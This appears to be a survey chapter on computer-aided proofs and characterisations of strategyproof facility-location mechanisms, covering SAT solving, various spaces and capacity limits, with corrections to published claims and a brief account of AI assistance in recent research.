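Geist and Peters (2017), in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, work through a larger example. Three voters rank three alternatives in any order, and the axioms are strategyproofness and the majority criterion, under which an alternative that most voters rank first must win. The formula has 648 variables and 12,048 clauses, and a solver shows that it is unsatisfiable in well under a second. The contradiction extracted from the formula involves only 5 of the 216 profiles, and a person can check it in a few minutes. Geist and Peters count nine clauses in the contradiction, but one of its four manipulations needs two clauses, so the full version has ten.

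Extraction tools can also treat a group of clauses as a unit. If each group contains the clauses of one axiom, the tool returns a minimal contradictory set of axioms. This set is not always the smallest, because a formula can have several minimal contradictions of different sizes. A researcher who wants the shortest proof has to list them all.

### What solvers have settled

*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) introduced the method with Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that combine individual rankings of at least three alternatives into a group ranking. Such a rule must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that its ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how the voters rank those two.

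Tang and Lin proved by induction that a counterexample of any size would yield one with two agents and three alternatives. That case has 36 profiles and 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules. Their formula had 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses, and the solver showed it was unsatisfiable in less than a second. The encoding Geist and Peters suggest, with one variable for each profile and each possible group ranking, would need only 216 variables.

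Tang and Lin also listed the rules that satisfy independence in the small case, whether or not they satisfy unanimity, and found only 94. Two are dictatorships, two always reverse one agent's ranking, and the other 90 never produce more than two different group rankings. They turned this pattern into a theorem for any number of agents, which implies Arrow's theorem. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), a commentary on the method, points out that the standard proof of Arrow's theorem relies heavily on unanimity, so it was not obvious that the theorem depends mostly on independence.

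Later research used solvers to find new theorems:

- Geist and Endriss, in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014), studied ways of extending a ranking of objects to a ranking of sets of objects. They tested combinations of 20 axioms and found 84 minimal impossibility theorems.
- Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, studied rules that elect any alternative that beats every other in majority votes. Moulin had shown in 1988 that with four alternatives and 25 voters, under any such rule some voter can do better by staying at home. They proved that 12 voters are enough and 11 are not.
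- Brandl, Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, covered voting rules that choose by lottery. Their solver also handles inequalities between numbers, which probabilities require. With at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike satisfies their versions of the two axioms.

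The last two cases were too large to write out in full. With twelve voters and four alternatives, there are about 10¹⁶ profiles. Brandt, Geist and Peters first solved an easier version of the problem, saw that its proof used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings, and wrote a formula for profiles built from those 10. Brandl and colleagues used about 10,000 profiles out of roughly a million. Using only some of the profiles is enough to prove an impossibility, because a rule that cannot exist on some of them cannot exist on all of them, but it is not enough to prove a possibility result.

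### From a small case to the theorem

A solver's result holds only for the numbers of agents and sites in the formula, so extending it takes a separate proof. The proof is easy for additional sites on a line. Suppose a mechanism satisfies the three axioms on a line with an extra site at one end. If we allow reports only from the other sites, efficiency keeps the outcome among them, so the restricted mechanism satisfies the axioms on the shorter line. An impossibility for few sites therefore carries over to more.

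Extending a result to other numbers of agents is harder. Geist and Peters mention cloning a voter, which turns a rule for n + 1 voters into one for n. But the cloned voter counts twice, so the new rule may not be anonymous. Cloning every agent avoids this. Suppose a mechanism for 2k agents in the plane satisfies the three axioms. Two agents can use it by each submitting k copies of their report. The resulting mechanism is anonymous and efficient, and it is strategyproof because changing an agent's copies from the truth to a lie one at a time never helps that agent. So if the three axioms are incompatible for two agents, they are incompatible for every even number. The incompatibility cannot extend to odd numbers, because the coordinate-wise median satisfies all three axioms there.

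A grid also differs from a continuous space in ways that can mislead in both directions. When all reports are at grid points, a mechanism for a whole street may still choose a site between them, such as the position of a phantom voter. A proof that no mechanism exists on the grid therefore does not immediately rule out mechanisms on the street.

Conversely, a mechanism can satisfy the axioms on a grid but not in the continuum. With two agents and only the four corners of a square as sites, the coordinate-wise minimum satisfies all three. In the whole plane it is inefficient, because both agents may prefer a point that is not a corner to the one it selects.

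Ties cause a similar problem on a line. If agents at 0, 50 and 100 care only about distance, an agent at 50 is indifferent between 0 and 100. This removes 54 of the strategyproofness clauses, so 14 mechanisms satisfy the axioms instead of 6. One new mechanism chooses the lowest report, except that it chooses 100 when the lowest report is 50 and some agent reports 100. In that case, an agent at 50 can only change the outcome to 0, which is just as far away. The same construction works at one end of any equally spaced grid, so a finer grid does not remove the problem. On a continuous street, only the medians satisfy the axioms, by Massó and Moreno de Barreda's theorem.

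Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, deal with the continuum directly. They study lotteries over locations on road networks, including closed loops, and ask how close the expected total distance can come to the minimum. Their first program bounds what any strategyproof lottery can achieve. It relies on a proof that every such lottery on the continuous network yields an equally good or better one with finitely many reports and outcomes. An earlier reduction of this kind, in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle*, may not preserve strategyproofness, and Rogowski and Dziubiński give a counterexample and a corrected version.

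Their second program checks a proposed lottery over the whole continuous network, using exact arithmetic. It either certifies the lottery or returns locations where the lottery fails. For three agents on a loop, the two programs show that the best strategyproof lottery has a worst-case ratio between 1.0591 and 1.10747.

Rogowski and Dziubiński also refute a claim in the 2019 paper on the circle that a mechanism is strategyproof. On a loop of length 8, the mechanism chooses one of three reports with probability proportional to its weight. A report's weight is the square of the length of the arc between the other two reports that excludes it, or 4 if that is larger. With agents at 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 4, 16 and 9, and the first agent's expected distance is 84/29 (about 2.897). If that agent reports 1, the weights become 4, 25 and 4, and the expected distance falls to 95/33 (about 2.879).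 The gain is less than 1%, which makes it easy to miss by hand.

### Proof assistants

A SAT solver checks a finite case, and people still have to check the encoding and the induction. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it can also check a proof of the general theorem. Geist and Endriss mention two proofs of Arrow's theorem checked this way, by Wiedijk (2007) in Mizar and by Nipkow (2009) in Isabelle. Geist and Peters report that Eberl (2016) used Isabelle to fully verify the impossibility for lotteries, whose proof began with a solver.

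As of late 2026, there seems to be no published formal proof of Moulin's theorem or of the theorem for the plane, although there could be an unpublished one in a code repository. The closest result is a bound on the coordinate-wise median's total distance. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates research papers into the proof assistant Lean. One of those papers was Gravin and Jia's, which proves that the median's total distance is at most about 1.547 times the minimum in any number of dimensions. The system produced machine-checked proofs of all four of that paper's main theorems, with more than a hundred supporting lemmas.

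The translation also exposed two faults in the paper's statements. One theorem included the claim that a bound never decreases as a parameter grows, but the paper supported this only with a plot. Two other theorems involved adding copies of a predicted location to the reports, and were false unless the number of copies was a whole number before rounding.

A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original theorem, so the system translates its Lean code back into English and compares the result with the original. Someone formalising Moulin's theorem would face the same problem with conditions such as whether the mechanism is peak-only and which preferences the agents may have.

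The proof of Moulin's theorem given above should be easy to formalise, since it uses only the order of points on a line. The theorem for the plane requires more, including the theorem of Bunt and Motzkin and the link between continuity and convex range. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the model usage for all seven papers that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalised came to about $13,700 at list prices.

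### AI assistance with new proofs

Several 2026 papers on strategyproof location describe their use of AI, and the division of labour varies widely. While Jia was developing the rigidity theorem, ChatGPT suggested the median algebras mentioned earlier and helped to find and summarise the standard results about them. Jia developed the arguments that the option sets are boxes and that all the boxes share the same axes. Jia also devised the strategy for turning mechanisms for large groups into anonymous mechanisms for small ones, and AI helped to formalise, organise and check that proof.

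Rogowski and Dziubiński delegated more, supplying research questions and mathematical ideas while OpenAI's coding system Codex, running GPT-6 Astra among other models, contributed substantially to the formulations and proofs. Codex also wrote the program that certifies lotteries, and Anthropic's Claude developed the one that bounds them. Claude Opus 5.5 then searched for good lotteries and bounds, choosing its own tasks over more than 100 experiments, while the researchers assessed progress each day. They accepted a bound only after the exact programs had certified it, so its correctness did not depend on the search being reliable.

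*The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) analyses a coordinate-wise median whose axes point in a random direction. The paper discloses extensive use of AI in the mathematical arguments and the computational checks.

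## Testing the result on other spaces and distances

Moulin's theorem and the theorem for the plane each fix a space, a class of preferences and a set of possible sites. To use either theorem in a different model, we can change these one at a time and check whether the listed mechanisms still satisfy the axioms and whether the proof still rules out all other mechanisms. For the second check, it helps to find the step in the proof that relied on the changed assumption.

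Existing mechanisms can fail the axioms if the class of preferences grows, and new mechanisms can satisfy them if it shrinks.

### Other ways of measuring distance

A *norm* is a rule for measuring the length of a vector, and so the distance between two points. It is *strictly convex* if a detour through a point off the straight line between them is always longer than the direct route. One example measures distance as the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinate differences.

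In 1993, Peters, van der Stel and Storcken extended their theorem for the plane to strictly convex norms, assuming that all agents use the same norm. The mechanisms are still coordinate-wise medians and the number of agents must still be odd, but the axes must now be orthogonal in the sense of the norm, meaning that adding a multiple of one axis direction to the other never makes it shorter. Otherwise, a site that is closer to an agent along one axis and no further along the other could still be further away overall.

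For the fourth-power norm, only two pairs of axes make the mechanism strategyproof, the coordinate axes and the diagonals. Suppose a designer instead uses axes in the directions (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. With agents at (0, 0), (20, 10) and (5, 15), the facility goes to (10, 5), at a fourth-power distance of 10.15 from the third agent. If that agent reports (12, 6), the facility moves there, and its distance from the agent's true location falls to 9.73.

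In three or more dimensions, the existence of a mechanism with all three properties depends on the norm. For straight-line distance there is none.

Dropping anonymity gives a larger family of efficient and strategyproof mechanisms, which *Strategy-proofness, Pareto optimality and strictly convex norms* (2001) describes completely for the plane. Most are medians in which certain coalitions, rather than simple majorities, decide each coordinate. The others depend on only three agents' reports, whose arrangement determines which median applies. According to *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (2018), a unanimous mechanism that no group can manipulate is a dictatorship in strictly convex spaces, as it is for straight-line distance.

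### Manhattan distance and a published claim

Manhattan distance adds up the differences in the two coordinates, like a walk along a grid of streets. It is not strictly convex, since going east and then north is as short as any other route to a point in the north-east. *Nearly Complete Characterization of 2-Agent Deterministic Strategyproof Mechanisms for Single Facility Location* (Lin, 2020) excludes Manhattan distance for this reason.

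One step that fails with Manhattan distance is the claim that the outcome stays the same when an agent moves towards it. Suppose the outcome is (2, 2) when an agent is at (0, 0), and the agent then moves to (1, 1). With straight-line distance, strategyproofness keeps the outcome at (2, 2). With Manhattan distance, the outcome could change to (3, 1) without giving the agent a reason to lie at either location.

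Walsh claims that with Manhattan distance, no mechanism for four or more agents in two or more dimensions is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof. This is false, because the coordinate-wise median has all three properties.

- It is anonymous, as before.
- It is strategyproof, because an honest report minimises an agent's distance along each axis, and therefore also the sum.
- It minimises the total distance, so it is efficient for the same reason as the geometric median.

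The argument works in any number of dimensions. It also works for an even number of agents if the mechanism always takes, for example, the lower of the two middle reports on each axis, because every point between them gives the same total distance. Walsh's next theorem is that the median minimises total Manhattan distance, which contradicts the theorem before it.

The error is that the proof doesn't cover every case. Walsh argues that away from any phantoms, a strategyproof mechanism for four agents must take the report of some fixed rank on each axis. The proof works out one case, the lowest report on the first axis and the second-lowest on the second. With agents at (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0), this gives (0, 0), and (1, 1) is better for the agent at (2, 1) and worse for nobody. Walsh says "similar constructions" deal with all other ranks, but they don't. Taking the second-lowest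 report on both axes puts the facility at (1, 0), which is one agent's favourite, so any move would make that agent worse off.

We can find the ranks that work by adapting the proof for the Euclidean plane. There, a mechanism was inefficient if every agent could be to the right of the outcome or above it. With Manhattan distance this isn't enough. If the outcome is (0, 0) and the agents are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), moving to (0.5, 0.5) helps neither of them. At least one agent must be both to the right and above. The four conditions on the ranks r and s therefore return with "at most n" in place of "less than n":

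- (n − r) + (n − s) ≤ n and (r − 1) + (s − 1) ≤ n;
- (n − r) + (s − 1) ≤ n and (r − 1) + (n − s) ≤ n.

For four agents, the weaker conditions allow rank 2 or 3 on each axis, in any combination. Walsh's example has ranks 1 and 2 and violates the first condition. The weaker conditions also allow phantoms. With three agents, for example, the designer can place two phantoms anywhere on one axis and take the ordinary median on the other.

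Walsh's proof has another gap. It uses a theorem of Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993) to show that the mechanism must treat the axes separately. But Jia points out that the theorem's class of preferences lets agents with the same favourite location differ in how much they care about each coordinate. When every agent uses the same Manhattan distance, further mechanisms might be strategyproof, so the proof would have been incomplete even if every pair of ranks had failed, and the mechanisms above may not be a full list.

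The claim also has a corollary, an impossibility for two or more facilities with Manhattan distance, which needs a new proof.

### Agents who weigh the axes differently

Border and Jordan's separable preferences, which let agents weigh the axes differently, force a unanimous and strategyproof mechanism to decide each coordinate separately.

The example from the section on the plane, with agents at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3), shows why the axes are given in advance. With diagonal axes, the facility goes to (2, 2). Suppose the agent at (0, 0) lives on a steep hill and counts each step north as three. The facility is then √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.32 away for this agent. If the agent reports (4, 0) instead, the facility moves there and is 4 away. With the usual axes, no weights let an agent gain by misreporting in this way, because getting as close as possible on each axis minimises the weighted distance.

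For an odd number of agents in the plane, the three axioms therefore leave a single mechanism instead of one for each angle:

- Border and Jordan's result leaves only generalised medians along the given axes.
- Efficiency rules out phantoms at finite positions. The class includes agents who weigh both axes equally, and the Euclidean proof applies to them.
- The ordinary median stays efficient when the weights differ. By the earlier count, some agent is neither to the right of the median nor above it, and a move to the right, upwards or both is worse for that agent whatever its weights. The same holds for the other directions.

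The result that a mechanism decides each coordinate separately depends on assuming unanimity or efficiency. For separable quadratic preferences, *Strategy-proofness on Euclidean spaces* (Storcken, Peters and colleagues, 1997) shows that strategyproofness alone implies neither continuity nor separate decisions for each coordinate.

The median is usually no longer strategyproof when preferences are not separable. Suppose a committee sets a tax rate and a spending level, and one member's favourite is (0, 0), but that member also wants spending to match taxes. If the others' reports fix the tax rate at 2, the member would rather have spending of 2 than 0, and so has a reason to misreport. Schummer and Vohra cite Zhou (1991) for an impossibility result on a much larger class of preferences, where only dictatorships remain.

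A designer can also fix the mechanism and ask for which preferences it is strategyproof. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, found the largest classes of preferences on which generalised medians stay strategyproof. These classes depend on how the mechanism divides power among the agents. At one extreme, a constant mechanism is strategyproof for all preferences.

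### Trees and loops

A tree is a road network without loops. On a tree, the three paths between any three points share exactly one point, which is their median. Suppose three streets, A, B and C, meet at a junction, and one agent lives on each. The median is the junction, so the facility goes there. The agent on street A can move the facility only by reporting a place on another street, which takes it further from that agent's home.

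Schummer and Vohra characterised all the strategyproof and onto mechanisms on trees for agents who care only about distance. Along the path between any two dead ends, the mechanism is a generalised median, and an agent who lives off the path counts as living at the nearest point on it. If two paths share a stretch of road and all the agents live on it, the medians for both paths must give the same point. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees* (2021) gives a characterisation for trees on which agents and facilities can be only at certain points.

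The outcome always lies between the agents' favourites, so these mechanisms are efficient. As on a line, a family of mechanisms satisfies the three axioms, whether the number of agents is odd or even.

A loop has no such median, because the shortest paths between three equally spaced agents have no point in common. Schummer and Vohra proved that every strategyproof and onto mechanism on a loop is a dictatorship.

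Their example of a loop is a clock face, on which a group chooses a meeting time. Suppose three people prefer 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and each wants the meeting as close as possible to their preferred time, measured around the dial. The proof uses the facts that the outcome is always someone's favourite and that the mechanism works the same way on every short arc, like a median on a line with all its phantoms at the ends.

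1. Suppose the outcome is 12. If the person at 12 moves back towards 9 in small steps, the outcome must follow. Otherwise it would jump to 4 or 8, and the person would do better by reporting the previous position.
2. The outcome is now 9, and the others are at 4 and 8. If the person at 4 reports 8:30, the outcome must stay at 9, because 8 and 8:30 are both closer to 4.
3. So when the reports are 8, 8:30 and 9, the latest one wins against the other two.
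4. If the person at 12 instead moves forward to 3, and the person at 8 reports 3:30, the same argument shows that 3 wins against 3:30 and 4. Here the earliest report wins.

An anonymous mechanism cannot do both, because on a short arc it would have to choose the latest report in one place and the earliest in another. Without anonymity, there is no contradiction if the mechanism chooses the same person's report each time, and that person turns out to be the dictator.

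Other agents can have some influence if the network also has dead ends. Schummer and Vohra give an example for a loop with one side street. If anyone lives on the loop, the facility goes to the point of the loop nearest to agent 1. Otherwise, it goes to the location of the agent nearest to the loop. In general, one agent is a dictator on all loops and on the roads between them, and generalised medians operate on the outlying trees, with limits that protect that agent. With two or more agents, an anonymous, strategyproof and onto mechanism therefore exists only on networks without loops.

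This conclusion depends on allowing every point of the loop. *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles* (Dokow, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) studies loops of equally spaced points. With 22 or more points, any strategyproof and onto mechanism places the facility within one step of one particular agent, but the other agents can still affect the outcome. For example, if the number of points is even, the mechanism can divide them into neighbouring pairs, choose the pair that contains agent 1, and let the other agents vote on which of its two points to use.

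Anonymous mechanisms exist on smaller loops, of up to 12 points for two agents, and of up to 14 points or exactly 16 for three agents. Dokow and colleagues found many of them by computer search. Three people can therefore use an anonymous mechanism to choose an hour on a 12-hour dial, but not on a 24-hour dial.

For three agents on a cycle of up to seven points, such as the days of the week, a simple mechanism leaves out the longest gap between neighbouring reports and chooses the middle report of the remaining stretch. If the reports are Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, the longest gap runs from Thursday to Monday, so the outcome is Wednesday.

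### Spheres and other curved surfaces

On a sphere, as on a loop, every strategyproof and Pareto efficient mechanism is dictatorial. Chatterjee and colleagues had proved dictatorship on the sphere under stronger conditions, such as strategyproofness against groups, but left open whether ordinary strategyproofness and Pareto efficiency are enough. Chen and Wang (2026) proved that they are in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, and showed that unanimity can replace efficiency. Their theorem covers any number of agents and the boundary of any strictly convex body in two or more dimensions.

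In the model, each agent has a favourite direction and wants the outcome to be as far as possible in that direction. This ranks points by their distance from the agent's favourite point only on a sphere, so on other surfaces the theorem is not about distance.

The proof for two agents again uses option sets. Chen and Wang show that when one agent's report is fixed, the other agent's option set is either the first agent's favourite point alone or the whole surface. Strategyproofness also prevents a switch between these two cases as the reports change, so the same agent always determines the location.

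They also show that the dictatorship result no longer holds if the outcome can lie inside the body, because a weighted average of the agents' favourite points is then unanimous and strategyproof. Agents could manipulate the average in the bus stop example, but here they want the outcome to be as far as possible in one direction, so they never think that it has gone too far.

If agents cared about straight-line distance inside the sphere, they could again gain by misreporting. Suppose two agents are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a circle of radius 1, and the outcome is the average of their reports. Honest reports give (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 from the first agent. If that agent reports (0.89, −0.45), the outcome is about (0.45, 0.28), which is about 0.62 away. Anyone applying the result on compromise should therefore check that linear preferences are realistic for interior points.

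Lotteries are another way to compromise. The average of a lottery over points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so Chen and Wang's theorem does not rule out such lotteries. *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (2026) studies how much they can protect risk-averse agents.

### When only some sites are available

The town in the first section could build only on four vacant plots. Suppose these are at 10, 30, 60 and 90 on a street, and three agents who care only about distance live at 15, 42 and 80. The median agent lives at 42, so the facility goes to the plot nearest to that agent's home, which is at 30.

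Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations*, uses a theorem of Massó and Moreno de Barreda to characterise the anonymous, efficient and strategyproof mechanisms when a facility can be built only at certain locations. They are exactly the disturbed medians described earlier that have gaps wherever building is impossible, at least one phantom at each end of the street and a fixed tie-breaking rule for each gap.

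The town can get the same result by asking for each agent's nearest plot. The answers would be 10, 30 and 90, with a median of 30 again. This works because moving an agent to the right never moves its nearest plot to the left. Asking for favourite plots is also more robust, since Weymark's theorem for arbitrary subsets of the line covers all single-peaked preferences over the plots.

Ties cause a problem for efficiency. Suppose the only plots are at 30 and 60, ties go to the left, and the agents are at 45, 45 and 50. The median is 45, so the facility goes to 30. But 60 is better for the agent at 50 and no worse for the other two. The mechanism is therefore efficient only in the weaker sense that no alternative is better for everyone. The two versions of efficiency allow the same mechanisms when every site on the street is available, but not here. For the ordinary median, the problem can be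 solved with a tie-breaking rule that depends on the reports, choosing the left plot if any agent is to the left of the midpoint and the right plot otherwise.

Restricting the sites can also increase travel. If the only plots are at 0 and 100, and there are 51 agents at 49 and 50 agents at 100, the median is 49 and the facility goes to 0, the nearer plot. The total distance is then 7,499, compared with 2,601 for the plot at 100. Walsh reports that the total can approach three times the minimum and that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a better guarantee.

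In the plane, moving the coordinate-wise median to the nearest available site is not strategyproof. Suppose three agents are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (4, −20), and the only sites are (0, 1) and (10, −5). The median is (4, 0), which is nearer to (0, 1), so the facility goes there, 21.4 from the third agent. If that agent reports (10, −20), the median becomes (10, 0) and the facility goes to (10, −5), which is 16.2 from the agent's true location.

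## Testing the result with several facilities or capacity limits

If a town builds two bus stops, each resident uses the nearer one. The mechanism returns a set of locations, and agents compare outcomes by their distance to the nearest location in the set. The three axioms keep their definitions, with this distance replacing the distance to a single facility.

Efficiency is easier to satisfy with several facilities. Any plan that puts m facilities at m different agents' homes is efficient, on a line or in the plane, because those agents travel nowhere and any other set of m sites would make at least one of them travel.

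### Two facilities without capacity limits

With two facilities on a line, several mechanisms satisfy all three axioms. Suppose four agents live at 0, 10, 40 and 100. The *extreme-point* mechanism places the facilities at the lowest and highest reports, 0 and 100. The *two-leftmost* mechanism places them at the two lowest distinct reports, 0 and 10.

With two facilities, a town can build at the lowest and highest reports, or at the two lowest distinct reports. Both rules are anonymous and efficient. Under the first, an agent between the two facilities can change the outcome only by reporting a place beyond one of them, which moves that facility further away. Under the second, an agent to the right of both facilities can change the outcome only by reporting a place to the left of the second one, which also moves a facility further away. For m facilities, a town can build at the j lowest and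 the m − j highest distinct reports, for any j.

These mechanisms differ greatly in how far people travel. If two agents live at 0 and 1 and three live at 1,000, the two-leftmost mechanism gives a total distance of 2,997, while the extreme-point mechanism gives 1. Walsh (2020), in the preprint of *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits*, cites a theorem of Fotakis and Tzamos that, for n ≥ 5 agents, the extreme-point mechanism is the only deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof one whose total distance always stays within a fixed multiple of the minimum. That multiple is n − 2.

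In the plane, Walsh claims that no mechanism for two or more facilities satisfies the three axioms if there are at least three more agents than facilities. The proof reduces the problem to a single facility and an even number of agents, where the theorem for the plane rules out every mechanism. For example, if four agents are at (0, 0) and a fifth is at (100, 100), efficiency puts one facility at each place. The fifth agent then stays fixed while the other four move within a small square next to the origin. If one facility always stays at (100, 100), the other serves only those four agents. With six agents, two stay at (100, 100), which again leaves four to move.

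The reduction has three steps to check:

- The theorem for the plane allows reports from anywhere, and here they come from a small square. This is harmless. We could enlarge a mechanism for a small square to a square of any size and, in the limit, to the whole plane, because all three axioms survive taking limits.
- Walsh argues that a nearby agent cannot gain by reporting (100, 100), because both facilities would then have to be there. That is wrong, since the other three agents are still near the origin. But the step is unnecessary, because any lie that helped an agent in the four-agent problem would also help it in the original one.
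- The far facility has to stay where it is. Efficiency ensures this only while the four agents are together. Once they spread out, building at two of their homes is efficient too, and the fifth agent has to travel.

The third step has a gap. On a line, the two-leftmost mechanism can leave the distant agent without a nearby facility in this way. Reports of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100 give facilities at 0 and 100, but if one of the agents at 0 reports 1 instead, the facilities are at 0 and 1. Walsh gives no reason why strategyproofness should prevent this in the plane.

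The claim may still be true. The obvious planar version of the two-leftmost mechanism, which builds at the two reports with the smallest first coordinates, is not strategyproof. With agents at (0, 0), (2, 9) and (4, 0), the third agent is 4 away from the nearest facility, but can reduce this to 3 by reporting (1, 0).

### Capacity limits and the inner-point mechanism

Schools and clinics have limited capacity. Suppose there are 2k agents and two facilities that take k each. The mechanism must then also assign each agent to a facility, and an agent may have to use the one that is further away.

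Anonymity needs a new definition in this setting. The 2020 preprint required only that permuting the agents leave the solution unchanged. The published version, *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits* (Walsh, 2022), requires that agents who swap reports also swap the places they go to. Agents who report the same place must therefore go to the same place. The extreme-point mechanism violates this. If the facilities take two agents each and the reports are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, the mechanism sends one of the agents at 1/4 to 0 and the other to 1.

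The extreme-point mechanism also stops being strategyproof. With agents at 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 1, the facility at 0 takes the first two, and the agent at 1/4 has to go to 1, a distance of 3/4. If that agent reports 0, it gets a place at 0 and travels 1/4, while the agent at 1/8 has to go to 1.

The *inner-point* mechanism, from *Facility Location Problem with Capacity Constraints* (2019), places facilities at the k-th and (k+1)-th reports from the left and assigns the left half of the agents to the first facility and the right half to the second. In the example, it places them at 1/8 and 1/4.

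It satisfies all three axioms:

- If the two middle reports differ, no two agents who report the same place are in different halves. If they are equal, everyone goes to the same place. The mechanism is therefore anonymous.
- An agent in the left half goes to a facility at or to the right of its home. It can change this only by reporting a place further right, and then both facilities are at least as far to the right as its old one. The same holds in reverse for the right half.
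- If the two sites differ, the agents who live there travel nowhere, so any improvement must keep both sites, and everyone already uses the nearer one. If the sites coincide, fewer than k agents live on either side. A facility that moved would have to take someone who doesn't want to go that way.

### Is it the only one?

Walsh's main theorem is that no other mechanism satisfies the three axioms. The proof, by induction on k, uses a stronger claim that also covers 2k + 1 agents, with facilities for k and k + 1 agents in a fixed order from left to right.

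For k = 1 and two agents, efficiency requires each agent to have its own facility. For three agents, Walsh says that efficiency puts the small facility at the leftmost agent and the large one between the other two, and shows that strategyproofness requires the large one to be at the middle agent. To get from k to k + 1, Walsh moves the leftmost agent to 0, treats it as fixed, and removes that agent and one place in the left facility. The claim for k then applies to the smaller problem. Walsh moves the agent back and repeats the argument from the right to get the result.

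Both parts have errors. With agents at 0, 0.4 and 1, it is also efficient to put the small facility at 0.4 for the middle agent alone and the large one at 1 for the other two, because the agent at 0 could gain only if one of the others lost. In the induction step, the removed agent still matters for efficiency. For example, it is efficient for agents at 0 and 0.4 to share a facility at 0.2, but without the agent at 0 the facility should move to 0.4. The mechanism for the smaller problem may therefore violate efficiency, which the induction needs. The preprint uses a similar step to argue that no mechanism satisfies the axioms when there is spare capacity, but the published version contains one that does.

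The theorem is nevertheless true. Here is a direct proof for k = 2, with reports x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₄.

1. If three or more agents report the same place a, everyone goes to a. Anonymity sends the three to one place, and they don't fit into one facility, so both facilities are there. If that place were not a, moving one facility to a would help two agents and hurt nobody.
2. If x₂ = x₃ = a, everyone goes to a. By step 1, the first agent could get a by reporting it, so it never goes further right than a. Similarly, the fourth never goes further left. The two agents at a go to the same place. If they fill one facility, efficiency puts it at a, and the other two agents share a facility that can only be at a. If they use both facilities, these stand together, and again that can only be at a.
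3. If x₂ < x₃, the first two agents share one facility and the last two share the other. By the earlier steps, either of the first two could get x₃ by reporting it, so neither goes further right than x₃. Likewise, neither of the last two goes further left than x₂. If a facility is to the right of x₃, the first two must both use the other one, and if a facility is to the left of x₂, the last two must. If both facilities are between x₂ and x₃, any other pairing is inefficient.
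4. By efficiency, the first two agents' facility lies between them. Let the second agent move right towards x₃ while the others stay put. It never goes to a place on its right, and when it reaches x₃, it gets x₃. Its option set therefore has no gap, since an agent just below the upper edge of a gap would go right to that edge. So the second agent always gets its own location, and by symmetry so does the third.

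Steps 1, 3 and 4 work for any k if step 1 uses "more than k agents". Step 2 then needs a longer argument, by induction on the number of agents who share the middle location.

### Dropping one axiom

Walsh also lists what becomes possible without each axiom.

Without anonymity, a serial dictatorship is Pareto efficient and strategyproof. Agents take turns in a fixed order. The first agent gets a facility at home, and so does the next agent who lives elsewhere. Everyone else picks the nearest facility that still has room.

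Without efficiency, the town can build both facilities at the median report, or both at 1/2 whatever anyone reports.

Walsh drops strategyproofness and proposes a repaired extreme-point mechanism, with special rules that apply only when k or more agents are at one place. If each facility can serve three agents and the reports are 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1 and 1, the mechanism still sends one of the agents at 1/4 to 0 and the other to 1. A simpler repair works for every k. If the two middle reports are equal, it builds both facilities there. Otherwise, it builds one at each end and sends each half of the agents to its own end. This mechanism is anonymous and efficient, but the agent at 1/4 in the earlier example can still manipulate it.

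### Spare places, unequal sizes and more facilities

Spare capacity allows more choice. With five agents and two facilities that hold three each, the town can build at the second and fourth reports and let the middle agent use the nearer facility. In general, with two facilities of capacity k and j spare places, the facilities go to reports k − j and k + 1. This is the inner-point mechanism when j = 0 and the extreme-point mechanism when j = k − 1. Walsh shows that every mechanism in this family satisfies the three axioms.

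The same sites work for five agents if one facility takes two agents and the other takes three. The larger facility goes on the side that the middle agent prefers. *Facility Location Problems with Capacity Constraints* (Auricchio, Wang and Zhang, 2024) combines these mechanisms into one for any two facilities that can each take about half of the agents.

A larger difference in size makes anonymity and efficiency incompatible if there is no spare capacity. Suppose the facilities take two and four agents, with three agents at 0 and three at 1. Neither group fits into the small facility, so whichever group uses it also uses the large one. By anonymity, both facilities are then in the same location, and all six agents go there. Moving the small facility to 0 or 1 would help two agents and hurt nobody.

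The same happens with three facilities that can each serve two agents, if three agents are at 0 and three at 1/2. Each group needs two facilities, so the groups share one, and all three facilities must be in the same place.

A town with three such facilities can keep strategyproofness by giving up efficiency. Auricchio and colleagues' mechanism divides the agents into blocks from left to right and builds a facility at the median of the middle block. It places the next facility at the nearest agent of the next block, unless the last agent of the middle block would then prefer to switch to it. In that case, the mechanism moves the facility outwards until that agent is indifferent between the two facilities.

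For nine agents at 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, the mechanism places facilities at 0, 1 and 3. Moving the facility at 3 to 2.5 would hurt nobody, but the agent at 2 could then travel 0.5 instead of 1 by claiming to live at 2.6. The mechanism is anonymous in a weaker sense, since agents who report the same location may go to different facilities but always travel equally far.

### When an impossibility is minimal

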